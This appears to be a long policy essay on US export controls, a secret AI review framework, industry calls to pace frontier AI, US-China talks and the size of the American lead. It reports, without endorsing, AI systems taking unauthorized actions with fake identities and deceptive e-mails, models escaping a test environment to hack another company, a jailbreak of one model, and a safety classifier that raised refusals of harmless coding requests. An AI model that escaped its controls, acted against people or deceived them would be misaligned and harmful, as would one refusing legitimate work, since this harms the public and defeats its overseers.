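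Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. All eight models that Anthropic tested on the exploit could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so others could repeat the comparison. The government published no evidence of its own. It lifted the controls after Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also led to more refusals of harmless coding requests.

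On the available evidence, Anthropic was probably right that this particular jailbreak gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. The government had better reason to worry about the underlying model. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in July the UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 with key safeguards switched off and access to the internet. The model took 17 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, part of a pattern that included fake identities and deceptive e-mails. A universal jailbreak of Fable 5 could have given the public access to similar abilities.

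Some of Anthropic's defenders suspected revenge. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out, and Rozenshtein noted reports that the government did not plan similar controls on comparable models. But two weeks later, the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon may explain why it got a threatening letter while OpenAI got a request, but officials were evidently worried about more than one company.

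Nobody had an agreed measure of how severe a jailbreak has to be before a government should act. Anthropic has since started drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how much skill it requires and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's own tests, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first criterion.

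### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick's authority came from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the detailed rules. BIS normally publishes new rules that apply to everyone. It can also tell a single company, in an "is-informed" letter, that the company now needs a licence for a certain export. The letter can be confidential and takes effect at once. BIS had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

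The letter to Anthropic cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a rule against exports that might reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The second ground fits a model that can find unknown software flaws, but it hardly explains a ban that also covers Canadians and Germans.

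Both grounds also require an export. The weights of Fable 5 never left Anthropic's control. A user in Paris sends a prompt and gets text back, without seeing the weights or the code. BIS had long treated this kind of remote use as a service that its rules don't cover. It said so in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June. In January the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that legislators thought BIS lacked this power.

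To cover foreigners inside the United States, the government needed the concept of a "deemed export". If an American company releases controlled technology to a Chinese engineer in California, the law treats this as an export to China. The question is whether letting someone use a model releases the technology in it. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, considers the government's best argument that it does, which is distillation. A rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers, so access gradually gives away some of the capability. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this.

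The essay answers by comparison with ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run a translated version called object code. Showing source code to a foreigner in the United States is a deemed export, but handing over object code is not, even though an expert can, with much effort, reconstruct something like the source from it. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chat with a model a controlled release.

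Rozenshtein, a law professor, was more sympathetic to the government and found its theory at least plausible. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. A working exploit might qualify, which would make some of a model's answers themselves exports. This is the stronger argument, because the user does receive the answer. But the letter controlled the models themselves, whatever users asked them. To justify that, the government would have had to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers.

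Legion, a legal-technology company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June after losing access to Fable 5. The government lifted the order a week later, before any court had settled the dispute, much as it had backed down in the hydrogen-bomb and encryption cases.

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration put model weights under export control for the first time. The rule required a licence to send the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ FLOP or more to most countries. It excluded open-weight models and had an exception for companies based in the United States and certain allied countries, according to the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The rule would not have affected Fable's customers, because none of them received the weights.

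The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding this rule, which it had never enforced. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described three policies that might replace it. The government could tighten controls, even on friendly countries, to "lock in a U.S. monopoly", loosen them drastically, or trade access for concessions, country by country. It had still not chosen a general policy when it wrote to Anthropic in June 2026. For four days at the end of that month, only approved American organizations could use Mythos 5, so the government's policy for that one model came close to the monopoly option.

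The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) finally removed the weights rule from its regulations in November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The same document limits Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centres by requiring a licence to send the chips to such a data centre, so it still controls a physical export. BIS did not need the theory in the June letter once it had time to write a proper rule on remote access.

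### Allies and customers

Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost it within days. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, French President Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. At that month's G7 summit, governments discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to the most advanced models. Any such scheme would exclude other countries.

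Chatham House argued that shutting out allied governments' AI safety institutes made everyone less safe, because the institutes help find out what the models can do. A commentator at CEPA, a Washington think tank on European policy, said that doubts about American reliability were justified and that the ban was irrelevant, since attackers mostly exploit badly made software that was already vulnerable.

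Governments that doubt their AI supplier can't easily replace it. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that few countries can train frontier models at the leaders' pace, because the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for such systems. They advise other governments to negotiate guarantees of access and to keep open-weight models running on their own hardware as a reserve. However, many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and Beijing could restrict future ones, which leaves most countries dependent on one of two governments that might cut them off.

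Domestic objections were mostly about procedure. Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) published a letter to Lutnick, dated 18 June, which said that the department appeared to have found a significant new use for export law. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that no other department had reviewed the order and that none had needed to (S&P Global, 2026). He denied that a phone call from Amazon had prompted the order and said the government had assessed the risk itself. Asked what would happen if the next company did not volunteer its models for testing, he said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

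### The unpublished framework

That answer makes it hard to regard the testing as wholly voluntary, and companies have behaved accordingly. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the 26 June letter recorded Anthropic's promise to work with the government on standards and releases for its models. Anthropic then offered officials earlier access to new models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and promised them staff and computing power for their tests.

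On the day of that letter, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners. OpenAI said only that it had told the government who the partners were, but Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that leading developers had given officials the right to approve customers for their most advanced systems. If those reports are correct, the government gained a say over individual buyers without passing a law or sending another letter like the one to Anthropic.

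On 4 August OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others met officials at the White House and agreed to a framework for the reviews. The administration chose not to publish it. According to Nolan, it reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and present a national-security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said the framework did not clearly define either term. Companies submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch, and officials from several agencies examine it for up to 30 days.

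The framework exempts open-weight models (see also Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*). This spares smaller American developers some trouble, although some of them fear that customers will prefer models the government has reviewed. The exemption also covers the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most, though a voluntary American review could not have done much about them.

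Both opponents and supporters of regulation disliked the secrecy. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, said a rulebook that only the companies can read doesn't work. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, argued that oversight of frontier AI should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus". The bipartisan bill would put it in a civilian-led federal framework.

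CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that the framework's text was still secret in September, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, found the same in mid-October. Conner, too, described a de facto licensing system. Outsiders could not tell, among other things, whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

### Other ways to take control

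Export law is only one of the tools a president could use. Procurement is the least contentious, because a government can generally choose what it buys. A directive of 5 June ordered agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their products. Proposed contract terms would let the government use AI for any lawful purpose. This pressures companies that want federal business, but Anthropic had already shown that a developer can refuse such terms and survive on other customers.

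The Defense Production Act is more forceful. But using it to claim the computing power for frontier training, as Hastings-Woodhouse suggested, would go well beyond the Act's usual purpose of getting things made.

Secrecy would be harder to impose on AI than on the bomb. Congress has passed no AI law like the born-secret rule for nuclear weapons. Under the ordinary classification system, officials can classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had it produced. They could classify their own test results, as the June order provides, or work done under contract. To classify a private company's methods, they would first need a contract, a stake in the company or a new law. A ban on publishing research would also face free-speech challenges under the First Amendment.

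Government ownership faces the clearest constitutional obstacles. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he could not do so without authority from Congress. Even with that authority, the government would have to pay fair compensation under the Fifth Amendment. Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single round in May 2026, so the whole company would cost far more. The government could more easily negotiate a stake, as it did in August 2025 when it took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel.

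### The argument over nationalization

Some analysts expect the government to get most of what it wants without owning AI companies. In 2024 Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis called this soft nationalization. They thought Washington would combine rules, contracts and oversight until it had enough control over AI companies to meet its security aims, with fewer drawbacks than a takeover. The Cairo Review similarly predicted that control would tighten gradually. Events in 2026 have fit this view well so far. Within about four months, officials went from having no formal role in Anthropic's April release to reviewing new models before launch.

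The case for full public ownership is that soft control leaves unelected people at private companies to decide what to build and how fast, and those companies answer to investors who want a return. A public owner could put safety or public benefit ahead of profit. It could also stop companies from racing each other, which a review just before release cannot do.

Opponents reply that ownership would concentrate power instead of checking it, since a state-owned developer could not have refused the Pentagon as Anthropic did. Thierer objects even to the present arrangement as arbitrary and burdensome. The June order partly supports that objection, because one department withdrew a product worldwide on evidence it did not publish. A takeover might also drive away the researchers on whom a company's value depends. Rozenshtein pointed out that even controls on foreign staff would make it very hard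 for American companies to keep the talent they need.

A licensing law with published standards has a good deal of support between these positions. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block a model if independent testing showed unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set standards and a defined process. Such a law could make the government's use of power more predictable. It would move towards a monopoly only if officials licensed very few developers.

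### Why the order did not slow development

Chatham House observed that restricting models just before release does not control or slow the frontier of development. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.6 while Fable 5 was still switched off supports this. The June letters did not limit how much computing power Anthropic could use or what it could train next. The closest thing to such a limit was the ban on access by the company's foreign employees, some of whom may have been needed to fix the jailbreak. Lutnick removed that ban after two weeks.

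The August framework could interfere a little more. During a review, companies are reportedly supposed to keep the model in a high-security environment and limit their own employees' access to it. Developers use their newest models to help build the next ones, so each review could delay that work by up to a month. But a company starts the review when its model is nearly finished, and it can use earlier versions freely until then.

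This timing also leaves a safety gap. In July OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Woodward and Rogoyski note that regulators have focused on the terms of public release, while this failure happened during a developer's internal testing.

The administration has never presented its controls as a way to slow AI down. The order of 2 June refers to "global AI dominance" and to deploying the best technology rapidly. The later Executive Order 14434 is titled *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, and BIS now writes "super intelligence" where it used to write "artificial intelligence". In the terms used for the older cases, the June letter was an act of denial, carried out so bluntly that Americans also briefly lost access to the models.

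Export law could not easily produce a freeze either, because it applies only when something goes to a foreigner. A company that trains a larger model in an American data centre with American staff exports nothing until it lets a foreigner have the model. To stop that training, the government would need an act of Congress, the companies' consent or a court willing to accept a very broad reading of the Defense Production Act.

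## What governments have said and done about slowing frontier AI

Export law can't stop an American company from training a larger model at home, but Congress could give the government that power. In the second half of 2026, many of the people who build frontier AI asked the US government to help create a way to slow the whole industry. President Trump refused to restrict development, and China kept pushing its AI industry to grow. In September the two governments agreed to talk about AI risks, but the agreement didn't limit AI development in either country.

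### The July request

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is a short public statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist; and Anca Dragan, who works on AI safety at Google. They wrote that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them.

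The signers asked the US government to back international work on technical and political ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, so that the option would exist later. They did not ask anyone to stop or slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, had talked to many of the signers and said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A few wanted more than the statement asked for. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, added a personal comment that survival depended on coordinating to slow the race.

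They turned to a government because a company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, and the world is hardly safer if the rivals carry on. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by continuing regardless of what the others do, although all would be better off if everyone held back. Countries face the same problem. A solution would have to let each company or country check that the others had slowed down.

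OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement within hours. According to Axios, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording and that he had talked with White House officials about the need to pace development.

### What the companies committed to

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training that summer after incidents that gave them reason to worry about their own models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that OpenAI's pause lasted two weeks and followed the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents of its own. Each company decided for itself what to pause and when to resume. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions".

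In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called on the whole industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities. He argued that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers now have plenty to study. Amodei thought that an extra year or two before AI reached critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk.

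Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's, to check whether it kept its safety promises. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei wrote that companies would find some kinds of coordination legally difficult without government support, since competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products. He also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

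Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reported that leaders of other large AI companies backed the call within two days. They did not offer to limit their own work. Altman said in a television interview on 29 September, "We are pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model". OpenAI had taken some action the day before, when it halted the rollout of a new model, but Altman did not say what would make the company hold back again. On the day of the interview, OpenAI launched a range of products designed to let AI act more independently.

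Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic later delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend. Anthropic also plans to try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to make later ones more capable. If it trained such a model every three months, the newest one would be unavailable for that research about 15% of the time, though researchers could still use older models.

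Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is much shorter than the extra year or two he had hoped for in September.

Amodei has never proposed a freeze. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe AI is possible. In June, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing. The two positions are compatible, since someone can want a way to pause without wanting to pause now. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Amodei's case against stopping depends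 on that belief, and he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise.

The companies also had business reasons to talk about safety. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and a rule that slowed every company would hurt each of them less than slowing down alone. Critics have accused Anthropic of hype and of seeking regulation that suits it. The training delays are better evidence of sincerity than the essays, because the delays set the companies back.

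### Trump's answer

Trump stated his position most clearly on 29 September, while launching a government chatbot. He said "I will never stifle the growth" of AI, because it would be bigger than the industrial revolution. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that he promised not to limit development or support calls for guardrails. He expected AI to produce enormous economic growth and described competition with China as a race with no second place.

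Later that day he and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being Trump's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including its potential to help with cyber, biological or chemical attacks. They should also keep it from breaking into computers in ways nobody intended.
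2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the process and receives the reports.

Companies were already doing some of this or had promised to. None of the four layers sets a capability level at which a company must stop, or lets the government halt training if an auditor finds that the controls have failed. The accord creates no new legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it.

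The signers acknowledged in the accord that it may later make sense to turn these steps into laws. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Alex Pascal, who heads Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, disagreed, saying that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself would reduce the risks, because the public bears the consequences of the companies' decisions.

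Trump's main strategic argument was that the United States was "leading by a lot". A long lead can also be an argument for pausing, but Trump wanted to extend it. He wanted to go ahead with AI partly because he thought China was behind, whereas Truman went ahead with the hydrogen bomb in 1950 because he feared that the Soviet Union would get one. Being far ahead doesn't make a leader stop if he expects large gains from continuing and doubts the danger.

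The economic stakes are also much larger than they were for the bomb. According to Axios, about 40% of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI, and a third of Americans' wealth is in shares. A president who ordered a freeze could crash the market within days, while the disasters he hoped to prevent would remain hypothetical.

### Pressure for restrictions in the United States

The broadest popular resistance to AI is to data centres. People in many communities have organized against new ones, and the opposition crosses party lines. In December 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on building them, partly to give democratic politics time to catch up. Frontier training depends on data centres, so enough local refusals could slow AI even if no government decided to slow it.

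But many opponents of data centres mainly object to higher electricity bills, water use or noise, and a company can address those complaints without training a smaller model. Trump said that the executives he met on 29 September had agreed to give more money to local schools or take steps to reduce energy costs. He suggested that data centres would have to go overseas if the opposition continued. That would weaken American control over frontier AI without freezing it.

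Several members of Congress have proposed making testing compulsory. A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would bar companies from releasing an advanced model unless they took part in a federal testing programme, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. The FRONTIER Act would put oversight under civilian leadership. Lotz reported at the end of November that the balance of power in Washington was about to shift and that calls for new restrictions were growing.

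Amodei's November outline for a federal law comes closer to proposing a slowdown. It includes risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can build better versions of itself without human guidance, and a requirement to pace frontier development. Even this would regulate the rate of progress rather than set a permanent ceiling.

The states have gone further than Congress. A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP but doesn't cap how much compute developers may use. The legislators behind three state laws on frontier AI have also urged the companies to agree immediately on a common pace. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge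 state AI laws in court.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

If an American slowdown depends on China, the talks between the two governments matter most. They held a formal meeting on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement limited one use of AI but did not stop either country from making AI more capable.

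Trump and Xi went somewhat further when Xi visited Washington in September 2026. They agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the benefits and risks of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Americans call the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and the White House said both sides had agreed to use Trump's term, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Xinhua still calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in the list of outcomes in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

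The governments did not explain what kind of incident would justify using the channel, or what each would have to tell the other. Some people compared it to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, which the two superpowers agreed to set up in June 1963, less than two months before they signed a ban on most nuclear tests. But the hotline did not limit any weapons, and the test ban came out of years of separate negotiation. Both countries could use an incident channel to help prevent a runaway AI agent from starting a conflict and still keep training larger models.

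Trump showed little interest in going further. "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading," he said on 29 September, four days after the visit ended. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) described this as a refusal of joint safety work despite the progress at the summit. A leader may want a way to handle emergencies with a rival and still refuse any deal that could reduce his advantage.

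The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, and Xinhua said it would meet in November. It is unclear whether it did. The American and Chinese armed forces also agreed to conclude as soon as possible a memorandum on preventing and communicating about crises, but Xinhua's summary doesn't mention AI in connection with it.

### China's policy

China's published policies favour faster AI development with more control over how companies use it. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a target for adoption of new intelligent devices and AI agents of more than 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The same plan supports open-source AI and encourages universities to count contributions to it towards students' credits. A government trying to freeze AI would be unlikely to set such targets, although it could partly meet them with existing models.

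Chinese officials also object to other countries or companies monopolizing AI. Premier Li Qiang warned in July 2025 that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, and proposed a global organization for cooperation on AI. The action plan that China published at the same time called for cross-border open-source communities and international work on safety. China had good reason to take this position, because American export controls limited its access to the best chips and open models helped its companies win users abroad.

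Beijing does acknowledge the danger. A safety framework issued under its internet regulator in September 2025 lists loss of human control among the risks of AI and warns that flaws in an open model can spread to products built on it. During his visit to Washington, Xi said AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). The same report notes that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity.

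China also has binding rules on releases. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms if they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. These requirements are stricter than the voluntary American review, but officials use them largely to control political content. The rules exempt research and development that a company doesn't offer to the public in China, so they don't limit training.

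Neither these rules nor the later plans limit how capable an open-weight model may be. The Chinese government could impose a limit. Its export-control list already covers some AI technologies, including the kind of recommendation algorithm TikTok uses, which it added in 2020 while the US government was pressing the app's Chinese owner to sell. So far the published policies encourage open releases, which make any American monopoly harder to keep.

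China rejected the American companies' call for pacing as a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Parts of Amodei's proposal gave China grounds for suspicion. He wrote in September that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the United States' lead, and he wants Washington to keep its export controls while it seeks China's cooperation on safety. India similarly objected to the nuclear test ban because it would have locked in the established powers' advantage. A government that is behind has little reason to accept a slowdown if its rival would stay ahead and could still deny it chips, although Amodei could answer that a dangerous AI system would threaten China too.

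### The European Union

Other governments have not agreed on a response either. White, in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, reported mixed reactions to the September appeal from policymakers around the world.

The European Union has some of the strongest legal powers over frontier AI. Its AI Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

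These powers could keep a dangerous model off the European market, but they would not stop an American or Chinese company from training it for use elsewhere. Europe is not trying to freeze its own AI either. The Commission plans to help pay for several "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each. European governments that lost access to Anthropic's models overnight in June have another reason to want their own.

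### Promises and binding rules

| Measure | Legal force | Effect on development |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's training pauses, summer 2026 | None | Interrupted some training for weeks |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | None | Delays use of a new model in capability research |
| White House accord, September 2026 | None | No limit; calls for controls and audits |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Political agreement | None |
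| California's frontier AI law | Binding | No cap; requires safety plans and incident reports |
| EU AI Act | Binding | No cap on training; regulators can restrict or recall a model |
| China's rules on public AI services | Binding | Can block a public service in China; exempt internal research |

The measures that slowed training were voluntary, while the binding rules mostly govern what a company does with a model or tells the authorities about it. A government could later use reporting rules and outside evaluators to enforce a freeze, since it would need to know who was training what. But this oversight is not by itself a sign that governments plan a freeze, since they also have examiners working inside banks without planning to stop banking.

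The best evidence that a slowdown is possible comes from the companies. Two of the leading developers paused training after their own models broke into other people's systems, and they lost weeks in a close race. This shows that competition doesn't rule out short pauses. But the firms decided when to resume, and a lasting government halt on every developer would be a much larger step.

The evidence against a freeze is stronger because it comes from the governments that would have to carry it out. Washington and Beijing both want more capable AI and expect to gain power and wealth from it. Trump's pledge is only a statement, and his administration has changed course quickly before. It issued the June order on Anthropic's models ten days after a presidential order that ruled out mandatory licensing. The pledge is therefore weak evidence of what he would do after a catastrophe, but it is good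 evidence of what he wanted in September 2026, two months after the industry's own scientists had asked for help.

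## How long a frozen lead in AI would last

President Trump's claim that the United States is "leading by a lot" is true of computing power, but the best American AI models are only months ahead of China's. If American companies stopped and Chinese ones continued, the lead would probably be gone within about a year. To make it last longer, Washington would have to slow Chinese developers down or agree with Beijing on a cap for both countries.

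### The gap between American and Chinese models

Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many tests into one index of AI capability. American models have led the index since 2023. Chinese models have trailed them by 7 months on average, with a range of 4 to 14 months. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind.

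The gap between closed and open-weight models also matters, because nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average, according to Epoch AI. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a similar gap in hacking skills. Testers had each model attempt 70 short tasks and a longer attack on a simulated company network. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks and from almost seven months earlier on the network attack. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

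These estimates vary with the test. AISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro five months behind on its short tasks, while CAISI found it eight months behind on a wider range of abilities. The estimates also rely on release dates, so they exclude any stronger models that companies have not released.

Some reports give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look smaller. According to Caixin Global (2026), Stanford University's AI Index put the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3% in October. Both figures compare test scores at one point in time, and a 3% difference can take months to close. The gap in months is more useful for judging a freeze because it shows roughly how long a frozen lead would last.

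### Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ranked it third that month, behind Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. By mid-September it had dropped to ninth, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), because four American companies had released better models. If those companies had frozen their work in July, K3 would have stayed near the top.

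The most careful public test of K3 is *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published a week after the model's release. The first part used 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measured how far a model could get in turning each one into a working attack. K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24%, but it never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the target. The best American models reached it on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

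The second part was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with about 20 computers. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Over ten attempts, K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 finished the whole attack once, while the two strongest American models finished it six and seven times out of ten.

The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary users would have got less from them. The simulated network had no defenders, and K3's overall rating came from the V8 test alone. Even so, the American lead in this field was clearly substantial in July. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. Since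 then, anyone with enough hardware has been able to run it.

### If only one country stops

During a freeze, the lead shrinks by one month for every month that rivals keep their pace. The lead lasts twice as long if they slow to half that pace.

| Lead when the leader stops | Rivals catch up at full pace | Rivals catch up at half pace |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 8 months |
| 7 months | 7 months | 14 months |
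| 14 months | 14 months | 28 months |

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) reach a similar figure in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but let others continue, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the race to superintelligence because it thinks the race could end in human extinction.

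But the rivals' pace depends partly on the leader. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, staff and data from what they get from the United States, for example by smuggling chips or copying American models. If American companies stopped developing better models, Chinese developers could still copy the existing ones, but would then have nothing better to copy. They might catch up quickly and then advance more slowly on their own.

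### Chips and data centres

Chips are the easiest input to deny to rivals. A few factories make virtually all high-end AI chips (Barnett 2026, *The Closing Window*). The fast memory these chips need and the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print their circuits also come from only a few companies. The most important of these companies are in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, so Washington needs its allies' help to keep cutting off rivals' supply.

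The United States has a much larger advantage in computing than in models. Just Security cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis that gave the United States about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China 14%. Feith, in a text published by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, says Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as the best from China's Huawei. He expects the ratio could reach 17 by 2027.

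The US government has not always tried to keep this advantage as large as possible. Until January 2026, its default was to refuse licences to sell high-performance AI chips to China. It then began judging applications for some of these chips case by case, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The law firm Baker McKenzie says Nvidia's H200 qualifies. American rules also restrict many essential chipmaking tools only for certain Chinese manufacturers, so others in China can still buy them.

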